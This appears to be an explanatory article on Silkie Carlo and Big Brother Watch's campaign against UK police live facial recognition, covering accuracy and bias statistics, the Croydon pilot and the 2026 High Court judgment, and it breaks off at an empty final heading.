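# Silkie Carlo's campaign against facial recognition and AI surveillance in the UK

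## Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch and the spread of live facial recognition

Silkie Carlo is a British civil-liberties campaigner who has directed the pressure group Big Brother Watch since January 2018. She is among the UK's best-known opponents of live facial recognition, which uses cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and immediately compare them with a watchlist of images of people the operator wants to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried the cameras in 2016 and now uses them on most working days. Carlo challenged the force in the High Court and lost in April 2026. In November the government promised a statute.

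### Career

Carlo graduated from Cambridge in 2012 in politics, psychology and sociology. She became involved in surveillance issues through Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who in June 2013 disclosed that American and British agencies were collecting communications in bulk. She campaigned for the Courage Foundation, which ran his defence fund, and learned encryption from Arjen Kamphuis, an IT consultant. *Information Security for Journalists*, the manual they wrote for reporters (Carlo and Kamphuis, 2014), starts with the laptop itself, because encrypting an email achieves little if somebody has already bugged the machine. It then covers browsing, file storage, email, messaging, phones and passwords. They were concerned that a government or company might target one reporter's source, or that an agency might collect everybody's data and search back through years of it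 once a person became interesting. In the preface, Carlo cited herself as proof that a "total novice" could learn the methods. Readers have downloaded the book more than 300,000 times, according to Big Brother Watch's *Our team*.

She then moved to the human-rights organisation Liberty, where she led work on technology and campaigned against the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which wrote the agencies' bulk powers explicitly into law. In Euronews' interview *Silkie Carlo* (2017), she said the Act "treats all citizens as suspects" and was the first legislation to let the government hack on a mass scale. She also launched Liberty's court challenge to the Act, according to the Centre for Investigative Journalism's biography *Silkie Carlo*. In December 2017 Big Brother Watch (2017) announced that she would take over from its chief executive, Renate Samson, the following month.

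### The organisation and its Strasbourg case

Matthew Elliott, a former chief executive of the TaxPayers' Alliance and of the Vote Leave campaign, founded Big Brother Watch in 2009. The group once worked from 55 Tufton Street, home to several right-wing think tanks, and people have tended to place it on the libertarian right. Cunliffe (2021) wrote in *Big Brother Watch's Silkie Carlo* that this was perhaps unfair. The Labour socialist Tony Benn and the Conservative David Davis both spoke at its launch, and the group has since criticised the policing of Black Lives Matter protests and police searches of sexual-assault victims' phones. Davis now sits on its board, which the peer Paul Strasburger chairs.

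Big Brother Watch gets most of its money from public donations. The group's *Funding* lists one current grant, from the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust. Past funders include the Open Society Foundations and the Digital Freedom Fund. The Andrew Wainwright Reform Trust and the cosmetics company Lush previously paid for work on facial recognition. The group says no funder can set its policy.

Lawyers know the group from *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, a case Carlo inherited. The group applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 4 September 2013, more than four years before she became director, with Open Rights Group, English PEN and the computer scientist Constanze Kurz. The Court later joined their case to two others. Together, the applicants challenged three practices revealed by Snowden's documents: the bulk interception of communications, the receipt of intercepted material from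 foreign agencies, and the obtaining of communications data (who contacted whom, and when) from phone and internet companies.

A first judgment in 2018 was largely in their favour, but they wanted a broader one and asked the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, to hear the case. It ruled in May 2021. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021), all 17 judges found that bulk interception and the communications-data regime had breached the rights to privacy and free expression. By 12 votes to 5, they found no breach in the arrangements for requesting material from abroad.

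The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has "end-to-end safeguards", with independent approval at the start and independent review afterwards. Britain's regime fell short in three respects: a minister authorised the warrants, warrant applications left out the categories of search term, and analysts could search for a named person's identifiers without prior internal approval. The Court also found that the regime gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material.

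In Big Brother Watch's *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe's highest human rights court* (2021), Carlo welcomed the ruling as a vindication of Snowden but regretted a "missed opportunity" to set clearer limits. She also said that mass spying had breached citizens' rights "for decades", which went further than the Court, whose findings concerned only an Act of 2000 that Parliament had since replaced. One judge, in a partial dissent, supported the campaigners' larger argument that mass interception is wrong because it puts everyone under suspicion. Carlo had made the same argument against the 2016 Act, and she applied it to cameras too.

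### How the technology works

A deployment begins with a watchlist, which officers assemble largely from photographs that police take on arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* calls the lists "bespoke" and says the Met makes each one no more than 24 hours ahead and deletes it straight afterwards. However, the lists are long and hardly vary in size from place to place. The force's log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), shows that on 6 January 2026 the list for Ilford, in east London, held 16,843 entries and the one for Harrow, in the north-west, held 16,834. The similarity suggests one citywide list with small local changes, though it does not prove it.

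The arrest photographs are themselves in dispute. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police could not lawfully keep images of people who were never charged or were acquitted. Biometric Update's *London police tout success of FRT, flout rules on use of custody* quotes a commissioner as saying that forces have continued to keep and use pictures of people they arrested but never charged.

Live facial recognition software detects faces in each frame of video, then crops and straightens them. A neural network turns each cropped face into a template, a long list of numbers. Engineers train the network on large collections of photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The same network converts the watchlist images into templates beforehand, and the system compares these with the templates from the video.

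The software scores each passing face for similarity to every template on the watchlist. If the best score reaches the match threshold, the software raises an alert. The Met used a minimum threshold of 0.64 throughout its 2026 log. This is a point on the software's own scale, not a 64 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, where the person flagged is not the person on the watchlist, but misses more wanted people.

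On 23 July 2026, live facial recognition cameras at Oxford Circus scanned an estimated 50,465 faces in just over six hours, checking them against a watchlist of 18,100 entries. That comes to more than 900 million comparisons, which produced 12 alerts. At a fixed threshold, a busier street or a longer watchlist means more chances for error.

Officers near the camera receive the alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. The Met counted all 12 Oxford Circus alerts as correct matches, but seven led to no action. Four led to arrests and one to some other outcome.

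Police systems automatically and immediately delete the template of any face that produces no alert. This addresses the fear of a growing database of passers-by, but it does less to answer Carlo's objection to the check itself and to what it might one day connect to. "You can't take your face off," she told Cunliffe in 2021, comparing the face to a barcode that unlocks data other people hold.

Police use the same matching in two other ways. In retrospective facial recognition, they compare a stored image with a database after the event. The Metropolitan Police takes these images from CCTV, mobile phones and members of the public, compares them with part of its custody image collection, and has a person review any match. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer chooses one person, photographs them with a handheld device and searches for that face on the spot, whereas live recognition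 checks everyone who walks past.

### From trials to fixed cameras

The Met first used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and for some years used it only every few months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police facial recognition*. The force began using it operationally in 2020 but stopped after February. Computer Weekly's *Met Police ramps up facial recognition despite ongoing concerns* reports that the force resumed in 2022 with six deployments, all around Leicester Square, Piccadilly Circus and Oxford Circus. In 2023 the Met used it at the King's Coronation, which alarmed Liberty because protesters were in the crowd. Byline Times (2023) also reported complaints about the force's vague records, one of which gave the location of a deployment only as "Islington", a whole borough. The 2026 log is more precise and often names the shop outside which the cameras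 stood.

Deployments rose steeply in 2024. The Greater London Authority recorded 212 between 2020 and 2024, 180 of them in the last year, with nearly two million faces scanned over the whole period. The Met's annual report for 2025 puts the number of faces at more than three million, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Entries in the Met's log for 2026 add up to about 295 deployments and 4.6 million faces by 16 October.

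These totals count faces, so a commuter who passes the cameras on two days is counted twice. The Met also logs each site separately, which inflates the number of deployments at big events. Over the Carnival weekend in August, it logged eight deployments at four sites around Notting Hill and scanned almost 293,000 faces. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the rise from six deployments in 2022.

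Until late 2025 the cameras generally came with a van that also carried the computers. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a pilot from October 2025 to March 2026 in which the Met put fixed cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, and monitored the pictures remotely. More than 470,000 people passed them. The Met judged the pilot a success, and in June 2026 it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In October, the newsletter Crow's Nest reported in *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) that Oxford Street would get permanently installed cameras in December. The Met switches its fixed cameras on only when officers are present.

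Other forces have followed. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 40,766 faces scanned in under six hours in Manchester city centre on one day in December 2025, and a deployment at the airport the next month. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that railway police spent £320,000 on a London trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests. They began taking the cameras into Tube stations in August, starting with Victoria.

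Councils are newer users of facial recognition. Preston has it enabled on 130 CCTV cameras and North Tyneside on 193, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), published in August. Neither council consulted the public first. North Tyneside runs watchlists across all its cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Preston told the reporters that it has a watchlist on only one indoor camera, for people banned from the town hall. So on the strict definition, Preston has one live facial recognition camera and 129 others that could be used that way. Harlow and the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham have announced plans of their own.

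### Objections to the expansion

When ministers said in January 2026 that they wanted to "ramp up" facial recognition, Carlo called the plan "a massive expansion of the surveillance state" on the BBC's *Politics Live* (Big Brother Watch, *Government RAMPING up facial recognition*, 2026). The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has described the technology as the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching.

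Carlo's colleagues have made many of the group's more detailed arguments. In July 2025, after the Met announced its thousandth arrest from live facial recognition, Madeleine Stone, then the group's senior advocacy officer, dismissed the cameras as "papering over the cracks of broken policing". The group pointed out that such arrests made up 0.15 per cent of all London arrests in the period, according to Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through live facial recognition*. That percentage shows that the cameras contribute little to total arrests, but not whether officers would have found those people without them, which is the comparison the police need to make their case.

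By the summer of 2026, Big Brother Watch was urging police forces to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament legislated. It asked the Met not to use the cameras in the West End, and in August it joined Liberty and six other organisations in a letter to Nottinghamshire Police, which was about to start using them. The force had described facial recognition as "just another tool". The signatories replied that scanning everyone who walks past treats each person as a suspect by default, according to the summary by Collings (2026) in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*. Carlo had made a similar argument about the Investigatory Powers Act nine years earlier.

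That argument fits handheld devices less well, since an officer chooses whom to scan. When the Met began a trial of them with 100 officers in November 2026, Jasleen Chaggar, the group's senior legal and policy officer, made a different argument. In a statement from Big Brother Watch (2026), she said that people in Britain do not generally have to identify themselves to police unless they have broken the law, and that a camera that identifies them anyway turns them into "walking ID cards". She added that almost a quarter of handheld scans in South Wales were of black and Asian people, who make up 7 per cent of the population there. The gap is wide, but the resident population is only a rough comparison because officers choose whom to scan.

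## How accurate and how biased police facial recognition is

### *Face Off* and the two ways of counting errors

Big Brother Watch published its first major report on police facial recognition, *Face Off: The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK Policing* (2018), four months after Carlo became director. Its researchers sent police more than 50 freedom-of-information requests and used the replies to count how often an alert had picked out the wrong person.

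The Met's trials had produced 102 false alerts, two correct ones and no arrests. South Wales Police recorded 2,451 false alerts and 234 correct ones between May 2017 and March 2018, and made 15 arrests. Its officers also stopped 31 wrongly matched people and asked them to prove who they were.

The group's headline claim was that 95 per cent of matches were wrong. That is roughly the average of the two forces' percentages, 98 and 91, which gives the Met's 104 alerts the same weight as South Wales's 2,685. Pooling all the alerts gives 91.5 per cent, which is still bad. The group also wrote that 0.005 per cent of South Wales matches led to arrests, but the correct figure is 15 out of 2,685, or 0.56 per cent, about a hundred times higher. Both of the group's figures made the cameras look worse than they were.

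Many of the Met's errors came from the Notting Hill Carnival. The cameras identified nobody there in 2016. In 2017 the Met had 528 people on its watchlist, and officers told campaigners that the system had produced about 35 false alerts in one day, after which they had stopped around five people. The weekend's only correct match was someone the police no longer wanted, because their list was out of date. Observers from Big Brother Watch, Liberty and the police-monitoring group StopWatch were allowed five to ten minutes with the system, during which it matched two women in the crowd with men on the list.

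Carlo called the technology "almost entirely inaccurate". The Met replied that it did not consider incorrect matches false positives, because officers checked each alert before confirming an identification, according to The Washington Times (2018). Police have since preferred to cite the false alert rate (false alerts divided by all faces scanned) rather than the false share (false alerts divided by all alerts), which *Face Off* used.

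Both sides can be right, because the share of alerts that are false depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the camera. Suppose a crowd of 100,000 passes, and the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of those who are not on the watchlist and catches 80 per cent of those who are. If 20 people in the crowd are on the watchlist, it raises about 10 false alerts and 16 true ones, so 38 per cent of alerts are false. If only two are on it, the software still raises about 10 false alerts but an average of only 1.6 true ones, so 86 per cent are false. The false alert rate is 0.01 per cent in both cases. The lower half of this table shows the same calculation with an error rate of 1 in 300,000, which is about what the Met now reports.

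| Innocent people flagged | Wanted people in the crowd | False alerts | True alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 1.6 | 86% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 20 | 0.3 | 16 | 2% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 17% |

The false alert rate is the chance that a passer-by who is on no watchlist will be flagged on one walk past the cameras. Once the software has flagged somebody, the share of alerts that are false matters more to that person and to the officer approaching them, because it is the chance that the officer has the wrong person. A police chief can also use this share to judge how much of officers' time goes on mistakes.

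Neither measure shows how many wanted people walk past unnoticed, which a police chief also needs to know. A force could get a very low false alert rate by setting the match threshold so high that the system almost never raised an alert. Liang reports that the railway police's fruitless London trial had just one false match.

### Watching the cameras

In *Stop Facial Recognition*, Carlo's group, Big Brother Watch, also reports that its observers have attended dozens of London deployments, where they hand out leaflets, watch whom the police stop, record incidents and sometimes intervene.

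The best-known incident happened in Romford, east London, in January 2019. A man who objected to being scanned covered his face as he passed the cameras, which drew the police to him. Officers surrounded him, and when he protested they fined him £90 for an alleged public order offence. The Register (2019) reported that the incident happened in May and that the fine was for covering his face. January is more likely, since the Met's trials ended in February, and by the campaigners' own account the fine followed his protest.

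Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, two University of Essex academics who observed the Met's trials, saw a general problem in the force running an experiment and a police operation at the same time. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), they pointed out that somebody who avoids the cameras is exercising their right not to take part in an experiment. But a police officer may treat the same behaviour as suspicious.

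Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) brought the monitoring to a much larger audience. It shows Carlo and her colleagues beside the cameras in London, but its central figure is Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Face Off* had cited MIT research that found an error rate 43 times higher for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. That research tested software that classifies faces as male or female. The results were a good reason to test police systems for bias, but they didn't measure how biased those systems were.

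Street monitoring is similarly limited, because observers cannot work out an error rate from the deployments they happen to attend. They can, however, show how officers treat people after an alert, which no laboratory test can do.

### From four wrong in five to fewer than one in a hundred

Fussey and Murray had much better access. They sat in the control rooms for the last six of the Met's ten trials, between June 2018 and February 2019, and followed each alert to its outcome. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers dismissed 16 as not credible. Officers tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the software had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

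Newspapers reported this as an error rate of 81 per cent, because only eight of the 42 alerts had proved correct. That figure counts the alerts for the four people who got away as errors, though nobody knows whether those alerts were wrong. If all four people were on the watchlist, and the officers were right about the 16 alerts they dismissed, 71 per cent of the alerts were false.

The figures for the stops did more damage to the Met's position, because in 2018 the force had relied on its officers to catch the software's mistakes. They caught some, but 14 of the 22 people they then stopped had been misidentified, and Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene". Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Met passed up its chance to reply to a draft, then attacked the findings when they came out.

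In May 2023 Big Brother Watch published a second major report, *Biometric Britain*, which pooled police alerts since the trials began. More than 89 per cent had been false, according to Biometric Update's *British lawmakers call for pause on use of live facial recognition*. (Big Brother Watch's *Impact Report 2023* (2024) mistakenly calls this an "accuracy rate" of 89 per cent.) The pooled figure describes the whole record fairly but is a poor guide to the current system, because it includes thousands of errors from 2017 and 2018. *Biometric Britain* also warned about soft biometrics, meaning traits that software infers from a person's body or face. Such software can work without identifying anyone, so more accurate matching would not address that concern.

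By then the technology had improved. That spring, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had published tests of the systems used by the Met and South Wales Police. Cambridge University's Minderoo Centre, which has criticised police use of facial recognition, said the results showed that accuracy had improved substantially, though it wanted more work on fairness and accountability.

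The Met's latest annual figures cover September 2024 to September 2025. The BBC reported that the force scanned more than three million faces and recorded 10 false alerts, a rate of 0.0003 per cent. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the 10. The deployments led to 962 arrests over the same period.

Deployment records show that the share of alerts that were false also fell, from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to South West Londoner. The annual figures, 10 false alerts and 962 arrests, are consistent with that. If every correct alert had led to an arrest, the false share would be about 1 per cent. Many correct alerts end without an arrest, so the true share must be lower.

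Part of this fall comes from longer watchlists. The Met looked for 528 people at the 2017 Carnival and now routinely looks for more than 16,000. A crowd therefore contains more people on the list, which would raise the share of true alerts even if the software had not improved. But a longer list also gives each innocent passer-by more chances of resembling somebody on it. An error rate of 1 in 300,000 with lists that long means that the software, or the Met's settings for it, has become much better.

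These are the force's own counts, and averages show little about how serious an individual mistake can be. Officers mistakenly stopped Shaun Thompson in February 2024, which led to Carlo's court challenge. He says they held him for about 30 minutes.

Big Brother Watch has changed its argument accordingly. In response to the annual report, it stressed that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest (Big Brother Watch, 2025). This is a complaint about whom the police put on their lists, since the software can recognise someone correctly even when officers have no reason to arrest them.

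### Who bears the errors

Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged in the Met's latest year were black. Big Brother Watch reports this as 80 per cent of misidentifications. The Met says the sample is very small and the imbalance is "not statistically significant".

Ten false alerts can be enough to detect bias if the imbalance is steep, depending on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were black, the probability of eight or more of the 10 false alerts involving black people by chance alone would be about 1 in 18. If a fifth were black, it would be about 1 in 13,000. The Met's reassurance is therefore sound only if roughly half the people who passed the cameras were black.

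Even a real racial imbalance in false alerts could come from the watchlist rather than the algorithm, though the cause would make little difference to the people officers stopped. A false alert happens only when a passer-by resembles someone on the list. If black people are over-represented on it, black passers-by will resemble more of the people listed, and an unbiased algorithm would still flag more of them.

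Laboratory tests can measure the software's performance separately from the effects of the watchlist and street conditions. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported the National Physical Laboratory's results for the Met and South Wales systems. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, says that the live system shows no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at some settings, and that the forces' retrospective and handheld searches showed no variation.

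In a statement from Big Brother Watch (2023), Madeleine Stone instead said the same results confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could use settings to mitigate. The two readings are compatible, because the false alerts that a low match threshold lets through fall unevenly across groups, but at a high threshold they are so rare that a test finds no reliable difference. Fairness therefore depends on the threshold the force chooses, and the Met's use of the system would become less fair if it lowered the threshold to catch more people.

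Results for one product also can't be used to judge another. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID for the Home Office, using the Met's equitability dataset. Police forces across the country use this software to search the Police National Database for retrospective facial recognition. The laboratory found statistically significant differences in error rates between white people and black or Asian people, and by sex and age, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

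The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier. According to DIGIT, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

Ministers expected training and human checks to protect the public from the algorithm's bias, and asked the police inspectorate to look into it, according to the UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition result is intelligence to follow up before acting, not evidence. Others uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action, according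 to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The inspectors also said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The promised remedy is a new national matching service that uses a different algorithm, from the company Idemia. The laboratory has also tested this algorithm, and the UK government says it will use the results to guide the algorithm's settings, operator training and the rollout.

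A test of Essex Police's system found a different kind of bias. The force uses Corsight's live facial recognition software and commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test it. They recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a real deployment. The system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Computer Weekly reported that it recognised men more often than women, and black participants significantly more often than those from other ethnic groups.

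Wilding and Booth wrote in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras were more likely to "target" black people, which readers could easily take to mean wrongful stops. The Cambridge study found that the cameras were more likely to correctly identify black people on the watchlist than white people on it. That is unequal enforcement, but it does not mean that innocent black passers-by faced more false alerts.

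Essex Police paused its facial recognition cameras, and an ICO audit made the pause public in March 2026. In a statement from Big Brother Watch (2026), Jake Hurfurt, its head of research, said the group had warned almost a year earlier that the force had not checked the algorithm's accuracy. He added that the force had scanned 2.5 million people in the county. By 20 March the force was ready to start using the cameras again, with revised policies and a software update that it believed had corrected the bias.

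### Do the cameras reduce crime?

The best-publicised evidence of benefit comes from the Metropolitan Police's fixed-camera pilot in Croydon. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, with one false alert among about 470,000 passers-by. The force also reported that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year before, and that violence against women and girls was down by 21 per cent.

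The arrests are the stronger part of the case. One was of a 36-year-old woman who had been wanted for more than 20 years over an assault in 2004, when she was about 14. Ordinary policing had failed to find her, but that doesn't settle whether finding her justified scanning a town centre. Her case is hardly typical, since others arrested were wanted for rape and kidnap. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that police mainly use the cameras to arrest people for theft, not violent crime. She credits much of her material to Big Brother Watch and Liberty. The Met says that more than a quarter of its arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, which could be true even if Garbett is right.

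Croydon was also a favourable place to try the cameras. According to Big Brother Watch, West Yorkshire Police scanned more than 31,000 faces in Leeds in late 2025 and made one arrest. At Croydon's rate, they would have made about 11.

The fall in crime is much weaker evidence. A comparison with the previous year cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of everything else that changed in Croydon, and the Met gave no figures for a similar town centre without them. If crime fell by 10 per cent there too, the cameras may have had no effect. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after a bad spell tend to improve anyway. It also chose Croydon because earlier deployments there had gone well, so both periods may have had facial recognition.

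The Met reported 173 arrests in six months, one for every 35 minutes of operation, which means the cameras ran for about 100 hours. To cut crime by a tenth, they must have helped take very active offenders off the streets or frightened others away for weeks afterwards. That is possible, but each operation also brought extra officers into the town centre, who might have had the same effect without any cameras.

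A better test would compare Croydon with several similar places over a few years and check whether crime moved to nearby streets. The Met has not released its full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ran such a test.

### Which of Carlo's claims have lasted

It was fair to call the alerts "almost entirely inaccurate" in 2018, but that description is now badly out of date for the Met. Big Brother Watch's *BBC – Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition* (2026) still called live facial recognition "authoritarian, inaccurate and ineffective in equal measure" as Essex prepared to resume using it. "Inaccurate" fits a system that had missed half the people it was meant to find, but not one with 10 false alerts in three million faces.

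Her group's warnings about bias have held up better. *Face Off* complained in 2018 that nobody had tested the Met and South Wales software for bias and that police saw little need to. The laboratory's results for those forces came in 2023. Its results for the national database came in 2025, 11 years after police could first search it by face, and showed that the concern was justified.

Carlo's central objection has always applied even to facial recognition that makes no mistakes. *Face Off* argued that checking the identity of every passer-by is disproportionate in itself.

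## The court challenges and the choice between a ban and regulation

Carlo has gone to court twice over the Met's cameras. Neither case led to a ruling on whether scanning everyone is disproportionate.

### The first claim and the *Bridges* ruling

In 2018 Big Brother Watch and Jenny Jones, a Green member of the House of Lords, brought a claim against the Met's facial recognition trials. The claim ended without a judgment. The first ruling on the technology came in a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man backed by Liberty, brought against South Wales Police.

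Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. By then nobody disputed that the police could use the cameras under their common-law powers, without a special Act. But the court found that South Wales Police's rules failed the human-rights requirement of "quality of law", under which rules allowing an interference with rights must be accessible and foreseeable and must guard against arbitrary use. The rules left too much to individual officers. One of the force's documents allowed them to put "other persons where intelligence is required" on a watchlist, and none set criteria for where the cameras could be used. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check its software for bias.

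Another part of the ruling has been less helpful to Carlo because it makes it harder to argue from the millions of faces scanned. The Court of Appeal held that scanning had a negligible effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist and was not stopped. It also held that this effect did not carry more weight just because thousands of others experienced it too. In the judgment in Carlo's second case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarised this as a matter of "judgment not multiplication".

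### Shaun Thompson and the Met's new policy

On 23 February 2024 Carlo was watching a deployment near London Bridge when the software flagged Shaun Thompson, a black volunteer with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people in areas affected by violence. Police stopped him because the software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. The brother was accused of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson himself.

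The officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They stopped questioning him after checking his brother's police record, and a passport photograph on his phone confirmed who he was. The stop lasted almost 30 minutes according to Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, and "over 20 minutes" according to its later *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

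Thompson and Carlo issued their claim that May. The Met asked the court to pause the claim during a review and published a new policy on 11 September. The claimants then dropped their case against the old policy, the Met paid Thompson a settlement, and the court had only the new policy to consider.

In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo said the challenge had "already led to a change" in the policy. The challenge may well have influenced the wording, since the Met admitted to the claimants' solicitors that parts of the old text were unclear. But the force had decided to hold the review on 14 March, ten weeks before the claimants issued the claim. Her group also credits the new policy with removing broad watchlist categories, including "victims", but the Met can still put victims of serious crime on a list if it has specific intelligence about where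 they will be.

The policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes, which the Met calls use cases.

| Use case | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or missing-person hotspot | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | For crime: suspects in the types of offence common there, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and people under certain court orders. For missing people: everyone the Met is searching for |
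| Protecting a public event or critical infrastructure | Within about 300 metres, or near the closest transport access | People sought for serious crimes or offences that threaten public safety, people with terrorism convictions and several related groups |
| Specific intelligence | Where the intelligence suggests the person will be | People wanted by the courts, suspects in serious crime, missing or vulnerable people, and victims of serious crime |

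To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they happened. Under the policy, a hotspot is an area in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for how fast crime is rising. The Met can put someone on a hotspot list for offences including violence, theft, drugs, criminal damage and immigration offences, so the policy does not limit the cameras to serious crime.

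### Why the judges upheld the policy

Thompson and Carlo relied on Articles 8, 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect private life, expression and assembly. Both sides agreed that all three claims depended on whether the policy had the quality of law. The claimants argued that it did not, because the definition of a hotspot was so broad that officers could choose almost any crowded place in London.

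Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, first estimated that hotspots and their surroundings covered 85 per cent of the city. After the Met objected that he had counted back gardens and the Thames, he repeated the calculation for roads and paths and got 62 per cent. The Met's own figure for the parts of hotspots where it could put cameras was 7.6 per cent. The last two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Utley's appears to be a share of London's roads, while the Met's is a share of all the city's land.

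The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. In their view, a policy was arbitrary if an officer's "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", rather than rules, determined where the cameras went. This did not depend on how much of a city the policy covered, so one that covered most of it could still be lawful. They contrasted the Met's policy with the stop-and-search power that the European Court of Human Rights condemned in 2010, which an officer could use on a hunch.

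The judges then distinguished the case from *Bridges*, in which South Wales Police had no criteria for places and vague ones for people. The Met must fit each deployment into a use case and draw up the watchlist to suit it, and a senior officer must refuse permission if the deployment would be disproportionate. The claimants objected that officers could identify a hotspot from "operational experience". The judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge of crime in London, applied to the same top-quarter test. They also found it "telling" that the claimants, unlike Bridges, had not named any missing safeguard.

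Holgate and Farbey gave some weight to the link between the people on a watchlist and the place where police use it, but their reasoning on this point is weaker. The Met's barrister conceded that people wanted by the courts and suspects in serious crime can go on any hotspot list, wherever they live. The judges answered that the extra names made no difference to innocent people walking past. Test results quoted in the judgment suggest otherwise. At the Met's old match threshold, the software wrongly flagged about 1 person in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, and 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. Both rates should be lower at the Met's current threshold, but a longer list still puts more innocent people at risk of a stop.

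The claimants also pointed out that the Met had used watchlists of exactly the same size in different places. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence, but said it concerned how the Met applied its policy, which was not the subject of the claim. The nearly identical lists for Ilford and Harrow in January 2026 raise the same doubt. Those lists could still comply with the policy if most of the names came from the categories that need no local connection, but then the link between people and places would have very little effect in practice.

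The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the statutory equality watchdog, intervened in the case. It accepted that responsible use of the cameras could help prevent crime, but wanted a stronger justification for using them at protests. It also asked the court to treat the technology as more intrusive than the *Bridges* judges had, given recent developments in artificial intelligence, but the court saw no significant change since 2020.

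The Commission's statistician had analysed 130 deployments over eight months, in which the Met scanned about 1.7 million faces. Police identified an average of about nine people per deployment, or 0.06 per cent of those on the list.

### Carlo as a witness

Carlo gave the court five witness statements. The judges accepted that she knew a great deal about how the cameras operate in London, but said that an expert witness must be impartial and that she "plainly adopts the role of an advocate". They ruled that most of her first statement was inadmissible opinion and refused to admit the third and fifth. The other two dealt only with earlier stages of the case.

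They excluded some first-hand observations. In her fifth statement, Carlo described asking an officer at London Bridge why he had tried to stop someone with a covered face. By her account, the officer agreed that covering one's face was legal but called it "suspicious activity" that entitled him to stop the person. This is useful evidence about how police behave around the cameras, but it did not help the court decide whether a written policy was clear enough.

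The judges directed some of their criticism at the lawyers, who have a duty to tell clients when evidence is irrelevant. The judges also refused to admit the last statement from the Met's own witness, Lindsey Chiswick, the national police lead on facial recognition. They said she and Utley had been playing "ping pong".

### What the claimants left out

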